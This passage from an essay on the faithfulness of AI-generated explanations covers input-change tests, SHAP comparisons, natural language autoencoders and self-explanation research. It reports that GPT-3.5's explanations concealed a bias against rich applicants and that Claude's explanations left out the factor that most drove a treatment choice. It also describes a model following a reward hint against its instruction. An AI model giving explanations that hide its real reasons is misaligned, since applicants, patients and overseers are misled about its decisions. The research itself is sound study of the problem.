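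GPT-3.5's explanations hid a bias instead. The model was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was rich. It still had the highest average score, so a bank that chose a model by average score could pick one whose explanations conceal discrimination.

In one medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but its explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

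Correlated facts distort this test too, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge. If a loan application gives the total owed and the monthly payment, removing the loan's length changes little, because the model can calculate it from the other two. The test would then measure a small effect for a fact the model relies on.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by different internal processes that happen to agree. When they ran several published tests on the same models and data, the results differed widely. The objection matters most to someone who wants to know how the model computes. An explanation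 that correctly predicts the effect of changes is still useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision.

### Deleting sentences from lessons

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used deletion to compare SHAP with language models' own reasons. The models scored teachers' feedback from 1 to 7, using transcripts of maths lessons. Eight smaller models, such as BERT, learned the task from examples, and SHAP ranked the sentences behind their scores. Nine large language models were prompted to give a score and list the ten sentences that had influenced it most. These "rationales" were lists of sentence numbers, so the study does not test explanatory prose.

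The researchers deleted the ten sentences one at a time and rescored the lesson after each deletion. They conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models, but the average change per sentence was 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the language models when each method was tested on its own scorer. The largest average, 0.039, came from a language model, Qwen3 235B. The averages use signed changes, so sentences that raised the score could cancel out sentences that lowered it. The raw changes are also hard to compare because the smaller models gave nearly every lesson a middling score.

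SHAP did clearly better when the researchers swapped the lists. Deleting the language models' sentences barely affected the smaller models, whereas deleting only SHAP's top sentence often shifted the language models' scores. The first result shows little about faithfulness, since the language models had listed reasons for their own scores. The second suggests that SHAP had found sentences that matter to several kinds of scorer. But the best of the smaller models had an average error of 0.96 points, no better than giving every lesson the same score, so a teacher would learn very little about their teaching from even a faithful explanation of such a model.

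### Putting a model's internal state into words

Another approach looks inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score fidelity as

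1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

Training raised this score from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, but the writing got steadily worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced fidelity only slightly, while rewriting them to be coherent reduced it a lot. A coherent rewrite removes contradictory claims, some of which evidently carried information about the activation.

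The researchers kept the text readable by starting from well-written summaries and penalising the model for drifting from their style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as fidelity rose. False claims about the text the model was reading remained common throughout training, so higher fidelity did not make the descriptions more truthful.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation. Similarly, a reference number lets a clerk retrieve a loan file without describing its contents.

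Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence from interventions. They asked a model for an odd number but hinted in the prompt that even numbers would be rewarded, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, converted the edit back into a vector and added it to the model's activation, which made the model give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link but argue that the state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

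Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the false claims by having an LLM judge reward true ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using the reward only in a short final stage of training made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. They also found that longer training made the descriptions less useful for some tasks, such as identifying the method behind a maths answer, while reconstruction kept improving.

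Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such descriptions help predict the effect of changing the input. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 runs. A second model predicted the outcome of many such edits, with or without access to one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

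Training a model to predict how its own answers would change worked better, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. However, a different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the first model had special access to its own workings. Earlier results are mixed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour even when the training examples describe its earlier behaviour.

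### Rereading the near-perfect scores

Input-change tests are easier to run on a bank's predictor than on a language model. A program can change one field exactly, and an ordinary predictor always gives the same output for the same input.

The results would let us estimate how many of the directions in a narrator's letters are true of the predictor. Suppose that reruns confirm 90% of the directions in the SHAP tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 98.6% of directions correctly, so if its errors are independent of those in the tables, about 89% of the directions in its letters would be true of the predictor. A perfect narrator would raise that only to 90%, while perfect SHAP tables would raise it to 98.6%. For GPT-4o mini, which reported 71.2% correctly, the figure would be about 67%, and improving the narrator would help far more than improving the tables.

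SHAP compares the applicant with the average, while a rerun compares two particular applications, so their results can differ even when the SHAP table is correct. If a predictor treats all loans over 30 months alike, a 48-month term can raise the risk above average, yet cutting it to 36 months would change nothing. A letter could then explain the decision correctly but give the wrong advice. To test the advice, the bank has to rerun the predictor with exactly the change the letter recommends, and update any related inputs, such as the monthly payment.

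Rerunning the model with a changed input can show that a low balance raises the predicted risk, but it cannot test the added reasons for this effect, such as that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion".
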